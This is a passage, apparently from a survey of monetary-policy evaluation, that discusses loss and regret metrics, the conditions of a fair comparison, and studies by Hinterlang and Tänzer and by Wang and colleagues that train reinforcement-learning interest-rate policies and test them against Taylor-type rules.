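The fourth test uses a model with different equations, as Levin and colleagues did, to expose rules that fit one economy too closely. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) points out that passing this test depends on the loss as well as the models. It describes a 2003 study by Levin and Williams, who used three models that differ in how people form expectations and how persistent the economy's movements are. Simple rules with moderate interest-rate smoothing did well in all three, provided the loss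 gave real weight to both inflation and output. When the loss included only inflation, no simple rule did well in all three.

Counting the models in which a rule passes can also mislead. Deák and colleagues point out that a rule may do well in every model except the one that fits the data best.

The last test lets households and companies change their behaviour in response to the policy. The usual SVAR exercise does not allow this. As Kitagawa and Martinalli explain, it assumes that people keep expecting the central bank to follow its historical rule, so every departure surprises them. This assumption is tolerable for small changes over a short period. But the path Kitagawa and Martinalli chose for United States interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006 required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which real lenders and employers would start to expect.

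In models with rational expectations, the other extreme, people adjust to the policy at once. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023) models an intermediate case, in which people pay closer attention to inflation once it passes a certain level, and inflation is then more volatile. Under simple Taylor rules, the economy spends much of its time in that state, and the central bank's loss is substantially larger than under the optimal policies or a strict inflation target. A simulator with fixed attention would leave out this extra loss.

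The result of even the last test depends on the researcher's assumptions about how people react, and a policy that passes it may still fail the easier ones. For example, a policy might do well when households react and shocks are small, but fail when shocks are large. The tests can also overlap. Levin and colleagues' experiment combined the last two, because the people in all four of its models have rational expectations.

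### Average loss and variance

Each test produces paths of inflation and output, which the researcher has to reduce to a few numbers. For policy p in economy k, with N runs of T quarters each, the average loss is

L(p, k) = (1/NT) × Σ [0.5(π − π*)² + 0.5y²]

where the sum covers every quarter of every run. With several economies, the researcher gives each a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

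Average loss across economies = Σ wₖL(p, k)

Deák and colleagues' measure of welfare across three models has the same form, with household welfare in place of the loss.

Many studies instead report the loss relative to a reference rule, often Taylor's:

Relative loss = 100 × [L(p, k) / L(reference, k) − 1]

A value of −20 means that the policy's loss is 20 percent below the reference rule's. If the reference rule is a poor one for that economy, this measure makes any policy look better than it is.

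Others report the long-run variances of inflation and output, which measure how far each strays from its own average. The average loss contains both variances and two further terms:

Average loss = 0.5[Var(π) + (mean π − π*)²] + 0.5[Var(y) + (mean y)²]

Researchers can compare the variances of inflation and output without choosing weights for them, but variances alone miss the lasting errors that a wrong estimate of the natural rate causes. A policy that holds inflation at 4 percent has an inflation variance of zero, yet with a target of 2 percent it adds 2 to the loss every quarter. Cochrane and colleagues plot output volatility against inflation volatility under the best rules for each model. If a policy lies above that curve, another rule could reduce one kind of volatility without increasing the other.

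### Worst case and regret

Averages can hide a disaster in one economy. Two other measures look for it:

Worst-case loss = the largest L(p, k) in any economy

Maximum regret = the largest L(p, k) − L*(k) in any economy

L*(k) is the loss of the best available policy for economy k. Regret therefore leaves out the part of the loss that no policy could have avoided. The measures can disagree about which policy is better:

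| | Economy 1 | Economy 2 | Economy 3 | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Policy B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.83 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Best attainable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | | | |

Policy A is nearly optimal in two economies and poor in the third, as one might expect of a policy designed for the first two. It has the lower average loss, but B has the lower worst-case loss and the lower maximum regret. The average is calculated with equal probabilities for the three economies. If the third had a probability above 42 percent, B would have the lower average loss too.

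Choosing B protects against the worst case but makes the average loss 10 percent higher than choosing A. Kuester and Wieland (2008), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, used four models to calculate this kind of increase. They found that full protection against the worst case raised the average loss moderately, but they also saw shortcomings in the worst-case approach.

One drawback of comparing worst cases is that the harshest economy can determine the ranking, even if policy makes little difference there. Suppose a fourth economy has a banking collapse in which A loses 5.1, B loses 5.3 and the best policy loses 5.0. A now has the lower worst-case loss, although it is only slightly better than B in that economy and much worse in the third. A's maximum regret is still 1.2 and B's is still 0.9, so B still looks safer on that measure.

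Measuring regret requires knowing the best possible policy, which researchers often do not. They can compute it exactly in a linear economy with a quadratic loss, but elsewhere they have to use the best policy they have found, which understates regret. Wieles and colleagues compare each rule with the best of the five they tested, so a rule with zero regret beat the other four, but a better rule may exist.

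Results for relative losses also depend on how a study averages them, which it has to state. Suppose the Taylor rule's losses in the first three economies are 1.2, 1.2 and 3.6. Its average loss is 2.0, and B's average loss is 8 percent lower. But B's loss is 50 percent higher than the Taylor rule's in each of the first two economies and 47 percent lower in the third, and the average of those three percentages is 18 percent higher.

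### Spirals and recovery

Some failures are too severe for an average to describe. In the backward-looking economy with a coefficient of 0.8 on inflation, a three-point overshoot reaches about 30 points after thirty years, so the average loss depends mostly on when the researcher stops the simulation. It is clearer to count such runs separately:

Spiral share = runs that end in an inflationary or deflationary spiral / all runs

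The researcher has to define a spiral beforehand, for example as inflation more than 10 percentage points from target and still moving away when the run ends. Rare spirals also take many runs to find. If 20 independent runs contain no spirals, the true share of runs with one could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Wieles and colleagues count the scenarios in which a rule meets a threshold, such as no deflation in any of 12 quarters. A rule with a response of 1.5 to inflation and a weight of 0.8 on last quarter's rate met this threshold in only 6 percent of scenarios. Another, with a response of 1.1 and a weight of 0.5, met it in 80 percent, but its regret for peak inflation was more than twice as large. None of their five rules was best on every measure. A threshold treats a slight miss the same as a severe one, so the 6 percent figure doesn't show how deep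 the deflation was.

For recovery time, researchers can adapt a formula from Wibowo and colleagues. It finds the worst point after the shock, then the first quarter from there on in which performance is back at a chosen level:

Recovery time = quarter of recovery − quarter of the shock

Recovery time is zero if performance never fell far enough to need recovery. If performance fell and did not recover, recovery time is the length of the observation window. A policy that recovers in the last quarter therefore gets the same score as one whose economy is still deteriorating, so the study should also report the share of runs that never recovered.

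The formula also needs to change because inflation can fall past its target and keep falling. The original definition would count the economy as recovered as soon as inflation reached the target, so a better one would require inflation to stay near the target for, say, four quarters. Wibowo and colleagues also measure the immediate effect of a change, but that is less useful here. Interest rates act with a delay, so the loss in the first quarter after a shock would be much the same under any policy.

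### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both policies the same information. If a learned policy receives last quarter's inflation as well as this quarter's, or the true output gap while the fixed rule gets a noisy estimate, part of its advantage comes from better data. Researchers can correct for this by giving the fixed rule the same inputs, with a coefficient on each. The comparison can also favor the fixed rule, if a simple learned policy lacks data that the rule uses.

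The learned policy and the fixed rule should also be designed and tested with the same loss function. The penalty for changing the interest rate matters most here. Suppose a learned policy has a loss of 2.0 and moves the rate by 2 percentage points every quarter, while a fixed rule has a loss of 2.4 and moves it by half a point. Adding a penalty of 0.25 times the squared change in the rate raises the learned policy's loss to 3.0 and the rule's to about 2.5, so the rule now performs better. Tuning a rule to change the rate gradually and then scoring it without the penalty therefore puts it at a disadvantage. Kitagawa and Martinalli leave the interest rate out of their main loss but add a smoothing penalty in an extension.

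For a fair comparison, the researcher should optimise the fixed rule's coefficients in the same simulator as the learned policy, with a similar amount of computing. Beating the round numbers that Taylor chose in 1993 may show only that optimisation works. But retuning the rule in each test economy would be unfair, because its coefficients would then reflect information about the test that was not available to the learned policy.

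The two policies should also face identical sequences of shocks. Using separate shocks does not favour either policy in advance, but one can then perform better only because its shocks were milder. Suppose the loss varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 under each policy, mostly because some runs have worse shocks. With separate shocks, the difference in loss between the policies has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If shared shocks give the losses a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to about 0.45, and the researcher needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

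*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, uses this kind of pairing. It matches each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that has the same starting state and the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Without a shared seed, the robot's actions differed between repeats of the same run. An economic test must give both policies the same shocks but let the resulting inflation differ. Giving both policies the inflation that actually occurred would assume that neither affects it.

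Finally, the researcher should train the learned policy several times. Rawat warns that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting values, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. A single run may therefore be unusually good or bad. Reporting only the best of several runs favours the learned policy. If ten policies are equally good and the error in measuring each one's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1, the one with the lowest measured loss will look about 0.15 better than it is. Choosing the best run is legitimate if the researcher then tests it again on new shocks.

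Chen and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, froze the resulting policies, and ran each policy for 20 paired episodes per disturbance. Each method therefore has 100 episodes per disturbance but only five independent training runs, and the margin of error has to be based on those five runs. If the average loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95 percent margin is about 0.25 on either side, which is wider than the 0.17 gap between the average losses of policies A and B.

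## Learning an interest-rate rule from United States data and testing it in other models

Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed twenty years of United States history under each of their learned policies, using the equations they had trained it in. The learned policies had lower losses than every fixed rule in this replay. The researchers also ran some of the learned policies in 11 models built by other economists, which is a harder test. Some did better than the best fixed rule and some did worse. The study came out in 2021, and *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) cites a 2024 version that was still a working paper.

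### Two simulators from 80 quarters of data

Both simulators use data from the third quarter of 1987, when Alan Greenspan became chairman of the Federal Reserve, to the second quarter of 2007. Hinterlang and Tänzer stopped there because their simulators leave out the large-scale asset purchases that the Federal Reserve began after the financial crisis. The 80 quarters include two mild recessions, and the policy rate never reached zero.

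The first simulator is an SVAR. With the estimated coefficients rounded to three decimals, its equations are

y = 0.383 + 0.908y₋₁ − 0.144π₋₁ + 0.273i₋₁ − 0.290i₋₂ + shock

π = 0.104 − 0.066y + 0.197y₋₁ − 0.112y₋₂ + 1.297π₋₁ − 0.312π₋₂ − 0.012i₋₁ + shock

where the subscripts −1 and −2 mean one and two quarters earlier.

In these equations, a one-point increase in the interest rate at first makes output rise, adding 0.27 points to the output gap in the next quarter. If the increase lasts, the two interest-rate terms nearly cancel from then on, and together they subtract only 0.017 points a quarter from the output gap. Output takes more than two years to fall below the level it would have had without the increase. The estimated direct effect on inflation is a reduction of 0.012 points, and an estimate at least that large would turn up about 42 percent of the time if the true effect were zero.

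Higher rates don't normally stimulate spending, so the equations probably reflect how the Federal Reserve behaved. It tends to raise its rate when it expects strong demand, so a regression associates high rates with strong output afterwards. Rawat describes the general problem that choices in observational data often correlate with unmeasured causes of the outcome. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually avoid this problem because they can try any action in their simulator. Here the simulator itself comes from observational data, so it has the same problem.

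The second simulator uses a small neural network for each equation, with the same inputs as the SVAR. The network computes several weighted sums of the inputs, passes each through an S-shaped curve, and adds up the results. The effect of the interest rate can therefore differ between a slump and a boom without the researcher having to specify how.

A flexible network can also fit noise in the data. To limit this, Hinterlang and Tänzer held back the last 15 percent of the quarters and stopped fitting when the errors in those quarters stopped falling. They used the same quarters to set the number of curves, trying one to ten with 30 random starts each, and chose three for output and four for inflation. The two networks together have 52 parameters, compared with 12 in the SVAR.

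The networks' average squared error is 22 percent smaller than the SVAR's for output, 48 percent smaller for inflation, and 25 percent smaller for the two combined. (The study's introduction gives 35 percent, which seems to be the average of 22 and 48.) The improvement is similar in the quarters held back, which Hinterlang and Tänzer take as evidence against overfitting. However, they had already used those quarters to choose the networks, which weakens this evidence.

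Fit is also only an indirect measure of whether the simulator gets the effect of the interest rate right, which it must do to be useful for training a central bank. These errors come from predicting one quarter ahead, which depends mostly on last quarter's inflation and output, so a network can predict well and still get the effect of the interest rate wrong.

### Actor and critic

The training algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a 2015 method that adjusts two functions together. The *actor* is the policy, which gives an interest rate for each state. The *critic* is a neural network that estimates the value of setting a given rate in a given state. "Deterministic" means that the actor gives a single rate rather than probabilities for many.

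The program starts an episode by taking inflation and the output gap from a randomly chosen quarter of the data. It then repeats these steps every simulated quarter:

1. The actor gives an interest rate, and the program adds random noise for exploration.
2. The simulator draws random shocks and computes the next quarter's inflation and output gap, which determine the reward.
3. The program stores the state, the rate, the reward and the next state in a memory that holds the latest 10,000 quarters.
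4. It draws 64 quarters at random from that memory. Many come from earlier episodes, when the policy was different.
5. It adjusts the critic so that its estimates for those 64 quarters come closer to the reward plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state.
6. It adjusts the actor in whichever direction raises the critic's estimates.

Suppose the program set a rate of 5 percent when inflation was 3 percent and the output gap was −1, and in the next quarter inflation was 2.8 percent and the gap was −1.2. The reward is −(0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 1.2²), or −1.04. If the estimated value of the new state is −20, the critic's target is −1.04 + 0.99 × (−20), or −20.84. If the critic's earlier estimate was −18, it was too high, and the program lowers it slightly.

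Each target depends on an estimate of the next state's value, so if the critic changed quickly, it would be trained on targets that kept shifting with its own errors. To prevent this, the program computes the targets from copies of the actor and critic that move only 0.1 percent of the way towards the current versions at each step.

Suppose the critic's estimate in the same state would be higher at a slightly higher interest rate. The program then adjusts the actor to raise the rate. In a linear actor, i = a + bπ + cy, it changes each coefficient in proportion to the input it multiplies, which is 1 for a. With inflation (π) at 3 and the gap (y) at −1, b rises three times as much as a, and c falls by as much as a rises. Quarters with high inflation therefore have the most influence on b, the response to inflation.

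Hinterlang and Tänzer built the zero floor into the actor, whose last step replaces any negative rate with zero. The simulated economy then responds to a rate that a central bank could really set. However, when the actor's formula gives −2 percent, a small change in its coefficients still leaves the rate at zero, so step 6 changes nothing. The actor therefore learns nothing directly from quarters in which its formula gives a negative rate, and a deep slump may have many of them.

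The training reward also differs from the loss used in the tests, because it includes an extra penalty for large misses equal to ten times the square of the miss. A miss of 2.0 points in one variable reduces the reward by 2, while a miss of 2.1 points reduces it by about 46. The extra penalty was meant to drive the policy away from bad states, but it meant that the program was partly optimising something other than the loss in the replay, which may have put the learned policies at a disadvantage.

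Ending episodes early may matter more. An episode stops once inflation and the output gap are close to target, so the program gains by getting them there quickly but gets little practice in keeping them there when new shocks arrive. More varied practice might have produced different policies, although Hinterlang and Tänzer report that narrower bands around the targets gave worse results.

### Choosing one policy from thousands

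Hinterlang and Tänzer derived six policies, two from the SVAR and four from the networks. Both SVAR policies are linear. One takes current inflation and the current output gap as inputs, and the other also takes last quarter's values. Two of the network policies are linear and use the same two sets of inputs. The other two are nonlinear and have 41 and 49 adjustable parameters, compared with three in the Taylor rule.

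Each training run produced 500 candidate policies, one per episode. For each linear policy, Hinterlang and Tänzer repeated the run with ten critic sizes, giving up to 5,000 candidates. They dropped candidates whose average loss was too large and those whose episode ended after one quarter or ran to the limit of 50. From the rest, they kept the one with the smallest loss in the economy's steady state.

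This is a weak way to choose a policy for its performance under shocks. Two policies that settle at the same point get the same score, even if inflation swings three times as widely under one of them before settling. The score therefore depends more on a policy's constant than on its responses.

The table shows the four linear policies beside two fixed rules. Where a policy also uses last quarter's inflation and output gap, each coefficient shown is the sum of those for the current and last quarters.

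| Policy | Response to inflation | Response to output gap | Rate at 2% inflation and no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule | 1.50 | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| Balanced-approach rule | 1.50 | 1.00 | 4.0% |
| SVAR, current inputs | 2.54 | 0.42 | 6.2% |
| SVAR, with lags | 2.99 | 0.61 | 6.2% |
| Network, current inputs | 1.35 | 0.78 | 3.6% |
| Network, with lags | 1.71 | 0.94 | 3.7% |

The last column differs greatly between the two simulators, although both come from the same data. In the SVAR, keeping inflation at 2 percent and output at potential requires a policy rate of about 6 percent. A policy trained in the SVAR therefore behaves as if the natural rate were about 4 percent, twice Taylor's figure.

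In the SVAR equations, inflation settles at 1.96 percent and the output gap at −0.02 under the learned policy with current inputs. Under the Taylor rule, they settle at about 2.5 percent and −0.6. Changing Taylor's natural rate from 2 to 4 percent, while leaving his two response coefficients alone, achieves most of the same improvement, with inflation settling at 2.0 percent and the output gap at −0.1.

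Hinterlang and Tänzer report one policy of each type but not how much the coefficients varied between training runs, and this variation could be large. Rawat points out that no theorem guarantees that algorithms like theirs reach the best policy, except in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

### Replaying 1987 to 2007

In the replay, Hinterlang and Tänzer treated each quarter's prediction error as that quarter's shock to the economy. They kept these shocks, replaced the Federal Reserve's interest rate with the rate from each policy, and recalculated inflation and output from 1987 onwards. Each quarter's results became the inputs for the next, so a policy's earlier rates affected later inflation and output. The Federal Reserve's actual rates reproduce actual history, so their loss is the same in both economies.

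| Policy | Loss in the SVAR economy | Loss in the network economy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual interest rates | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Inflation-tilting rule | 1.93 | 4.41 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Learned, linear, current inputs | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Learned, linear, with lags | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Learned, nonlinear, current inputs | – | 1.04 |
| Learned, nonlinear, with lags | – | 1.08 |

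Each row for a learned linear policy gives the losses of two different policies, each tested in the economy it was trained in. The fixed rules were not trained in either economy.

In the SVAR economy, the best learned policy has a loss 8 percent below the Taylor rule's and 6 percent below that of actual policy. Most of the gain comes from inflation, where the average squared miss falls from 0.91 under the Taylor rule to 0.66, while for output it falls only from 3.01 to 2.95. One would expect both results if the better constant accounted for most of the gain in an economy where the interest rate has little effect on output.

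The differences are much larger in the network economy, which is where the study's headline figures come from. The study reports that, compared with actual interest rates, the learned nonlinear policies reduce the central bank's loss by over 43 percent and the linear ones by over 35 percent. The balanced-approach rule, which economists had proposed long before, reduces the loss by 32 percent, also compared with actual rates. Compared with that rule, the best linear learned policy reduces the loss by 9 percent and the best nonlinear one by 19 percent.

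For a fair comparison, the linear learned policy with current inputs can also stand in for an optimised fixed rule. The best nonlinear policy's loss is 12 percent lower than the linear policy's. All of that gain comes from output, where the average squared deviation from target falls from 1.69 to 1.35, while for inflation it rises from 0.68 to 0.74.

In all three pairs in the table, the policy with lags has a higher loss than the one without, which suggests that training did not find the best policies. A policy that receives last quarter's values could ignore them, so the best policy with lags should be at least as good as the best one without. Luck could have contributed, because a policy that is better on average can do worse in one particular twenty-year series of shocks. The selection criterion, which ignores shocks, could also have picked the wrong candidates.

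The replay is a mild test because it contains no economic relationship that was absent from the policies' training. Hinterlang and Tänzer fitted the equations to data from these twenty years, drew the starting points for training from the same data, and then tested the learned policies on the shocks from that period.

### Why the Taylor rule collapses in the network economy

Under the Taylor rule, inflation in the network economy drifts up for years while output drifts down. The average squared deviation from target is 4.07 for inflation and 10.66 for output, so output is typically more than three points from potential.

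The Taylor and balanced-approach rules begin to diverge in 1990, when inflation is around 3 percent and output is 2 percent below potential under both. The Taylor rule sets the interest rate at 4.5 percent and the balanced-approach rule sets it at 3.5 percent. In most models, the higher rate would bring inflation down faster, but in the fitted inflation equation, a higher rate lowers inflation only when output is above potential. When output is below potential, a higher rate and a further fall in output both raise inflation.

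The Taylor rule's higher rate therefore pushes inflation up. In the fitted output equation, inflation above target lowers output, and the lower output pushes inflation up again. The rule does little to stop this because its two terms offset each other. If inflation rises by one point while output falls by three, the rule's interest rate does not change. Under the balanced-approach rule, a fall of 1.5 points in output is enough to offset the same rise in inflation, and any larger fall lowers the rate. The output gap can then close, and inflation levels off.

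This explanation is incomplete, because the inflation-tilting rule would set a higher rate than the Taylor rule in the same state, at 5 percent, yet its loss is 4.41, compared with 7.36 for the Taylor rule. Hinterlang and Tänzer found that the divergence was less pronounced when they started the replay after 1990, although the ranking of the policies stayed the same. They conclude that both of these fixed rules respond too weakly to the output gap for this economy.

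That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the equations, and the relationship between interest rates and inflation in a slump is probably an artefact of fitting. Hinterlang and Tänzer trace the odd response to output to the 1990s, when a large negative output gap closed while inflation fell, partly because computers were getting cheaper. Economists would call this a favourable supply shock, but the network has no input for supply, so it can represent the episode only as a general tendency for rising output to lower inflation whenever output is below potential.

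The effect of the interest rate may have a similar origin. The Federal Reserve cut its rate from about 8 percent to 3 percent in the early 1990s, while output was weak and inflation was falling. Low rates and low inflation therefore appear together in the slump quarters of the data, even if the cuts did nothing to reduce inflation.

Higher interest rates could, however, raise prices, because companies that borrow to pay wages and suppliers would have higher costs and might pass them on to customers. In a slump, this could outweigh the effect of weaker demand if prices hardly respond to idle capacity. But the study does not test this explanation, and the SVAR fitted to the same quarters shows no clear direct effect of the interest rate on inflation in either direction.

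History also counts against the fitted relationship. Taylor's formula closely tracked the Federal Reserve's rate from 1988 to 1992, and inflation did not drift upward afterward. In the simulator, the same formula sets off a long rise in inflation from 1990. That rise is more likely to come from an error in how the simulator models slumps than from a real risk that happened not to materialize.

An artefact in this relationship would affect the learned policies as well as the Taylor rule. High interest rates in a slump lead to poor outcomes in the simulator, and the linear policies trained in it respond more strongly to the output gap than those trained in the SVAR. If the relationship is an artefact, their advantage in the replay may come partly from exploiting it. Hinterlang and Tänzer present the replay as a demonstration that the algorithm works and do not claim that the network is the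 true model of the economy. They recommend re-estimating the network regularly as new data arrive.

### Eleven models by other economists

In the second test, Hinterlang and Tänzer used 11 models from a public database instead of the two fitted simulators. They replaced the interest-rate rule in each model with the four linear learned policies and the three fixed rules, one at a time. Three of the models date from before the financial crisis: a small backward-looking model by Rudebusch and Svensson, a small forward-looking model, and the Smets–Wouters model. The other eight came after the crisis and add features such as banks with limited capital, a housing market, government spending and taxes, or trade between countries.

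In all of these models except the backward-looking one, people adjust their expectations to the new rule, so the Lucas critique applies much less here than in the replay. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that future work could instead have private agents learn alongside the central bank. Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) do part of this in *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* by replacing the fully rational households in a DSGE model with neural networks.

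For each model, Hinterlang and Tänzer computed the long-run variances of inflation, the output gap and the interest rate. They divided each variance by its value under the Taylor rule and averaged the ratios over the models, so a result below 1 means that a policy produced less variance than the Taylor rule on average.

| Policy | Inflation | Output gap | Average of the two | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
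| Taylor rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inflation-tilting rule | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced-approach rule | 1.34 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| SVAR, current inputs | 0.43 | 1.34 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| SVAR, with lags | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| Network, current inputs | 1.54 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Network, with lags | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The two learned policies with lags have the lowest averages, 0.79 and 0.81. The one trained in the network economy is also the only policy in the table that beats the Taylor rule on both inflation and output, and it keeps the interest rate slightly steadier. This is the study's best evidence that a learned policy can work in an economy it was not trained in.

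The learned policies that use only current inflation and output did less well, averaging 0.88 and 1.11. The inflation-tilting rule, a fixed rule with the same two inputs, did better than both, averaging 0.85, although nobody had tuned it to any of these models. The learned policies with lags had inputs that none of the fixed rules received, so part of their advantage may come from the extra information.

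Performance in the replay was a poor predictor of performance in the 11 models. The learned policy with current inputs had the lowest loss of any linear policy in the network economy, but it did worse than every other policy in the 11 models, including the Taylor rule. The inflation-tilting rule had more than three times that policy's loss in the network economy but a clearly better average across the 11 models. Hinterlang and Tänzer attribute the learned policy's high inflation variance to its response of 1.35 to inflation, the weakest in the group. That response suited the network economy because higher rates could raise inflation there, which is not how most other models work.

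Lags also raised the loss in every pair in the replay but lowered the average variance in both pairs here. The lags may not be the only reason, because both policies with lags also respond more strongly to inflation in total than their counterparts without them.

The averages lean heavily on the newer models:

| Policy | Three pre-crisis models | Eight post-crisis models |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation-tilting rule | 0.91 | 0.83 |
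| Balanced-approach rule | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| SVAR, current inputs | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| SVAR, with lags | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Network, current inputs | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| Network, with lags | 1.00 | 0.74 |

In the older group, the policy trained in the network economy with lags is no steadier than the Taylor rule, and the best learned policy only ties with the inflation-tilting rule. The advantage of the learned policies therefore depends on which kind of model one trusts. Hinterlang and Tänzer consider the newer models more realistic because they include banks and housing, and the older group has only three models, too few to say much about it.

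The ranking also depends on how the score counts the interest rate's variance. The SVAR policy with lags keeps inflation steadiest, but its interest rate varies 32 percent more than the Taylor rule's. When Hinterlang and Tänzer average all three variances, it scores 0.97, behind the inflation-tilting rule at 0.87. The network policy with lags scores best, at 0.85, but the gap is too small to say with any confidence that it beats the inflation-tilting rule.

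Hinterlang and Tänzer also optimised simple rules separately for nine of the 11 models to see how much room for improvement was left. These rules average 0.66 on inflation and output with current inputs only, and 0.55 with lags. No central bank could use them in practice, because it would have to know which model was right, and the two missing models make the comparison inexact. But the results indicate that the learned policies, at 0.79 and 0.81, were well short of the best that simple rules with the same inputs could do.

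Hinterlang and Tänzer did not compare the learned policies with stronger fixed rules from the literature. None of the three rules they tested includes last quarter's interest rate, although Levin and colleagues had found that rules with a large weight on it did much better in forward-looking models. Hinterlang and Tänzer left out the first-difference rule because it makes past deviations from the rule permanent, and price-level targeting because it is a different strategy. Both choices are reasonable for a study that demonstrates a method.

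The test also leaves out the constant in each policy. Hinterlang and Tänzer used linearised models, which describe deviations from each model's steady state, so every policy had the right natural rate. That favours the two SVAR policies. If the natural rate were 2 percent, the SVAR policy with current inputs would assume a natural rate 2.2 points too high, and inflation would settle about 2.2 / (2.54 − 1), or 1.4 points, below target. The variances would not show this shortfall.

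Linearising also removed the zero floor on interest rates, so the tests in the 11 models do not show how any policy performs in a slump deep enough to exhaust interest-rate cuts. Hinterlang and Tänzer claimed that training with the floor in place was one of the advantages of reinforcement learning, but these tests could not measure it.

### The nonlinear policies

The two policies that did best in the replay were not tested in the 11 models because a neural-network policy does not fit into linearised equations. Flak notes that testing one would require more accurate approximations of how each model behaves away from its steady state. The only evidence about these policies outside their own simulator therefore comes from their shape.

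Both policies look sensible in ordinary conditions. With output at potential and inflation at 2 percent, the nonlinear policy with current inputs sets a rate of 3.9 percent, close to the Taylor rule's 4 percent, and it sets a rate of zero whenever inflation is negative. Hinterlang and Tänzer also ran the policies on actual data from after 2007, without letting their decisions affect the economy. The nonlinear policy with lags kept the rate at zero until 2014, longer than any other policy in the study, though the Federal Reserve did not raise its rate until the end of 2015.

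More worryingly, in a boom, when inflation is above target and output is well above potential, the policy with current inputs lowers its rate as output rises further. There is no obvious reason for this in the simulator, where a higher rate reduces both inflation and output in that region. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that such states may never have occurred in training, because the output gap in their data peaks at 2.4 percent.

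The policy with lags instead levels off at a rate of around 5.5 percent when output is above potential and inflation is about 4 percent. Its rate must have some ceiling because the S-shaped curves inside the network have limited output, however large their inputs. If the ceiling is near 5.5 percent, inflation of 7 percent would leave the real rate at −1.5 percent, and higher inflation would lower it further. Despite its losses in the network economy, the Taylor rule would set a rate of at least 11.5 percent at that inflation rate.

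## Learned and fixed interest-rate rules in linear and nonlinear economies

In an economy with linear equations, a quadratic loss and no floor under the interest rate, the best policy is a linear formula, so training can at best match a well-chosen fixed rule. A learned policy has more room to improve on a fixed rule in a nonlinear economy, such as one where people stop believing in the inflation target after a period of high inflation. Hinterlang and Tänzer's learned policies gained more in their nonlinear economy than in their linear one, but the two simulators also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

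### Learning with a table

Wang and colleagues fitted a linear simulator to United States data for 1955 to 2025. Its three equations predict inflation, unemployment and the output gap from last quarter's values and the policy rate, and random shocks are added to the predictions. The loss in one quarter is

Loss = (π − 2)² + 0.5(u − 4.5)² + 0.1(Δi)²

where u is the unemployment rate and Δi the change in the interest rate. Each quarter the program can raise the rate by half a point, lower it by half a point or leave it alone. That is slow by recent standards. Between March 2022 and July 2023 the Federal Reserve raised its rate by more than five points, while a policy with this step could have raised it by about three.

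The most successful of their learners used *tabular Q-learning*, which needs no neural network. The program divides inflation, unemployment, the output gap and the policy rate into six or seven ranges each, which gives 1,512 possible states. For every state it keeps three numbers, one per action. Each number, written Q(s, a), estimates the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each simulated quarter, the program corrects one of the 4,536 entries:

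Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.99 × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward. Suppose the entry for leaving the rate alone in some state is −600. The program leaves the rate alone, receives a reward of −10, and arrives in a state whose best entry is −580. The new estimate of the value is −10 + 0.99 × (−580), or −584.2. The program moves the entry a tenth of the way toward this estimate, to about −598.4.

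During training, the program explores by picking a random action in one out of every ten quarters. After training, the policy looks up the current state in the table and takes the action with the highest entry. A table can represent a response of any shape, but it treats all inflation rates within one range alike, and the entries for rare states are based on few visits.

### A small gain in a linear economy

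Wang and colleagues scored each policy by its return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode of up to 80 quarters. Returns closer to zero are better. The table shows six of the nine policies in their main results:

| Policy | Mean return | Standard deviation | Mean loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615 | 310 | 11.27 |
| Deep Q-network | −681 | 438 | 12.44 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 | 12.43 |
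| "Tuned" Taylor rule | −696 | 517 | 12.83 |
| Never change the rate | −715 | 409 | 12.94 |
| SARSA | −786 | 447 | 14.18 |

The deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network. SARSA, the worst learner, keeps a table but updates it using the action the program takes next, even if that action is random, rather than the best action.

The best learner's mean return is 68 points above the Taylor rule's, an improvement of about 10 percent. But returns vary so much between episodes that the gap is only about 0.16 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues call the gap between Q-learning and the deep Q-network negligible, and that gap is slightly larger, at 0.175.

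The 68-point gap could be due to chance. Each policy ran for 100 to 200 episodes. If each faced its own random shocks, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about 116 points with 100 episodes and 82 with 200. Picking the best of several learners also overstates how good it is. If the six learners in the main results were equally good, the highest score would be about 40 to 50 points too high. Four of the six did worse than the Taylor rule.

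The stronger argument for the Q-learning policy is that its returns vary much less than the Taylor rule's, probably because it had fewer disastrous episodes. Most of the difference comes from inflation, where the Q-learning policy's average loss is 8.63 with a standard deviation of 4.74, against 9.85 and 7.86 under the Taylor rule. But never changing the rate also gives steadier returns than the Taylor rule, and its average return is only slightly worse. Changing the interest rate seems to do little good in this simulator. Wang and colleagues estimated the rate's effect by ordinary regression on historical data, so the estimate may partly reflect how the Federal Reserve behaved, as in Hinterlang and Tänzer's equations.

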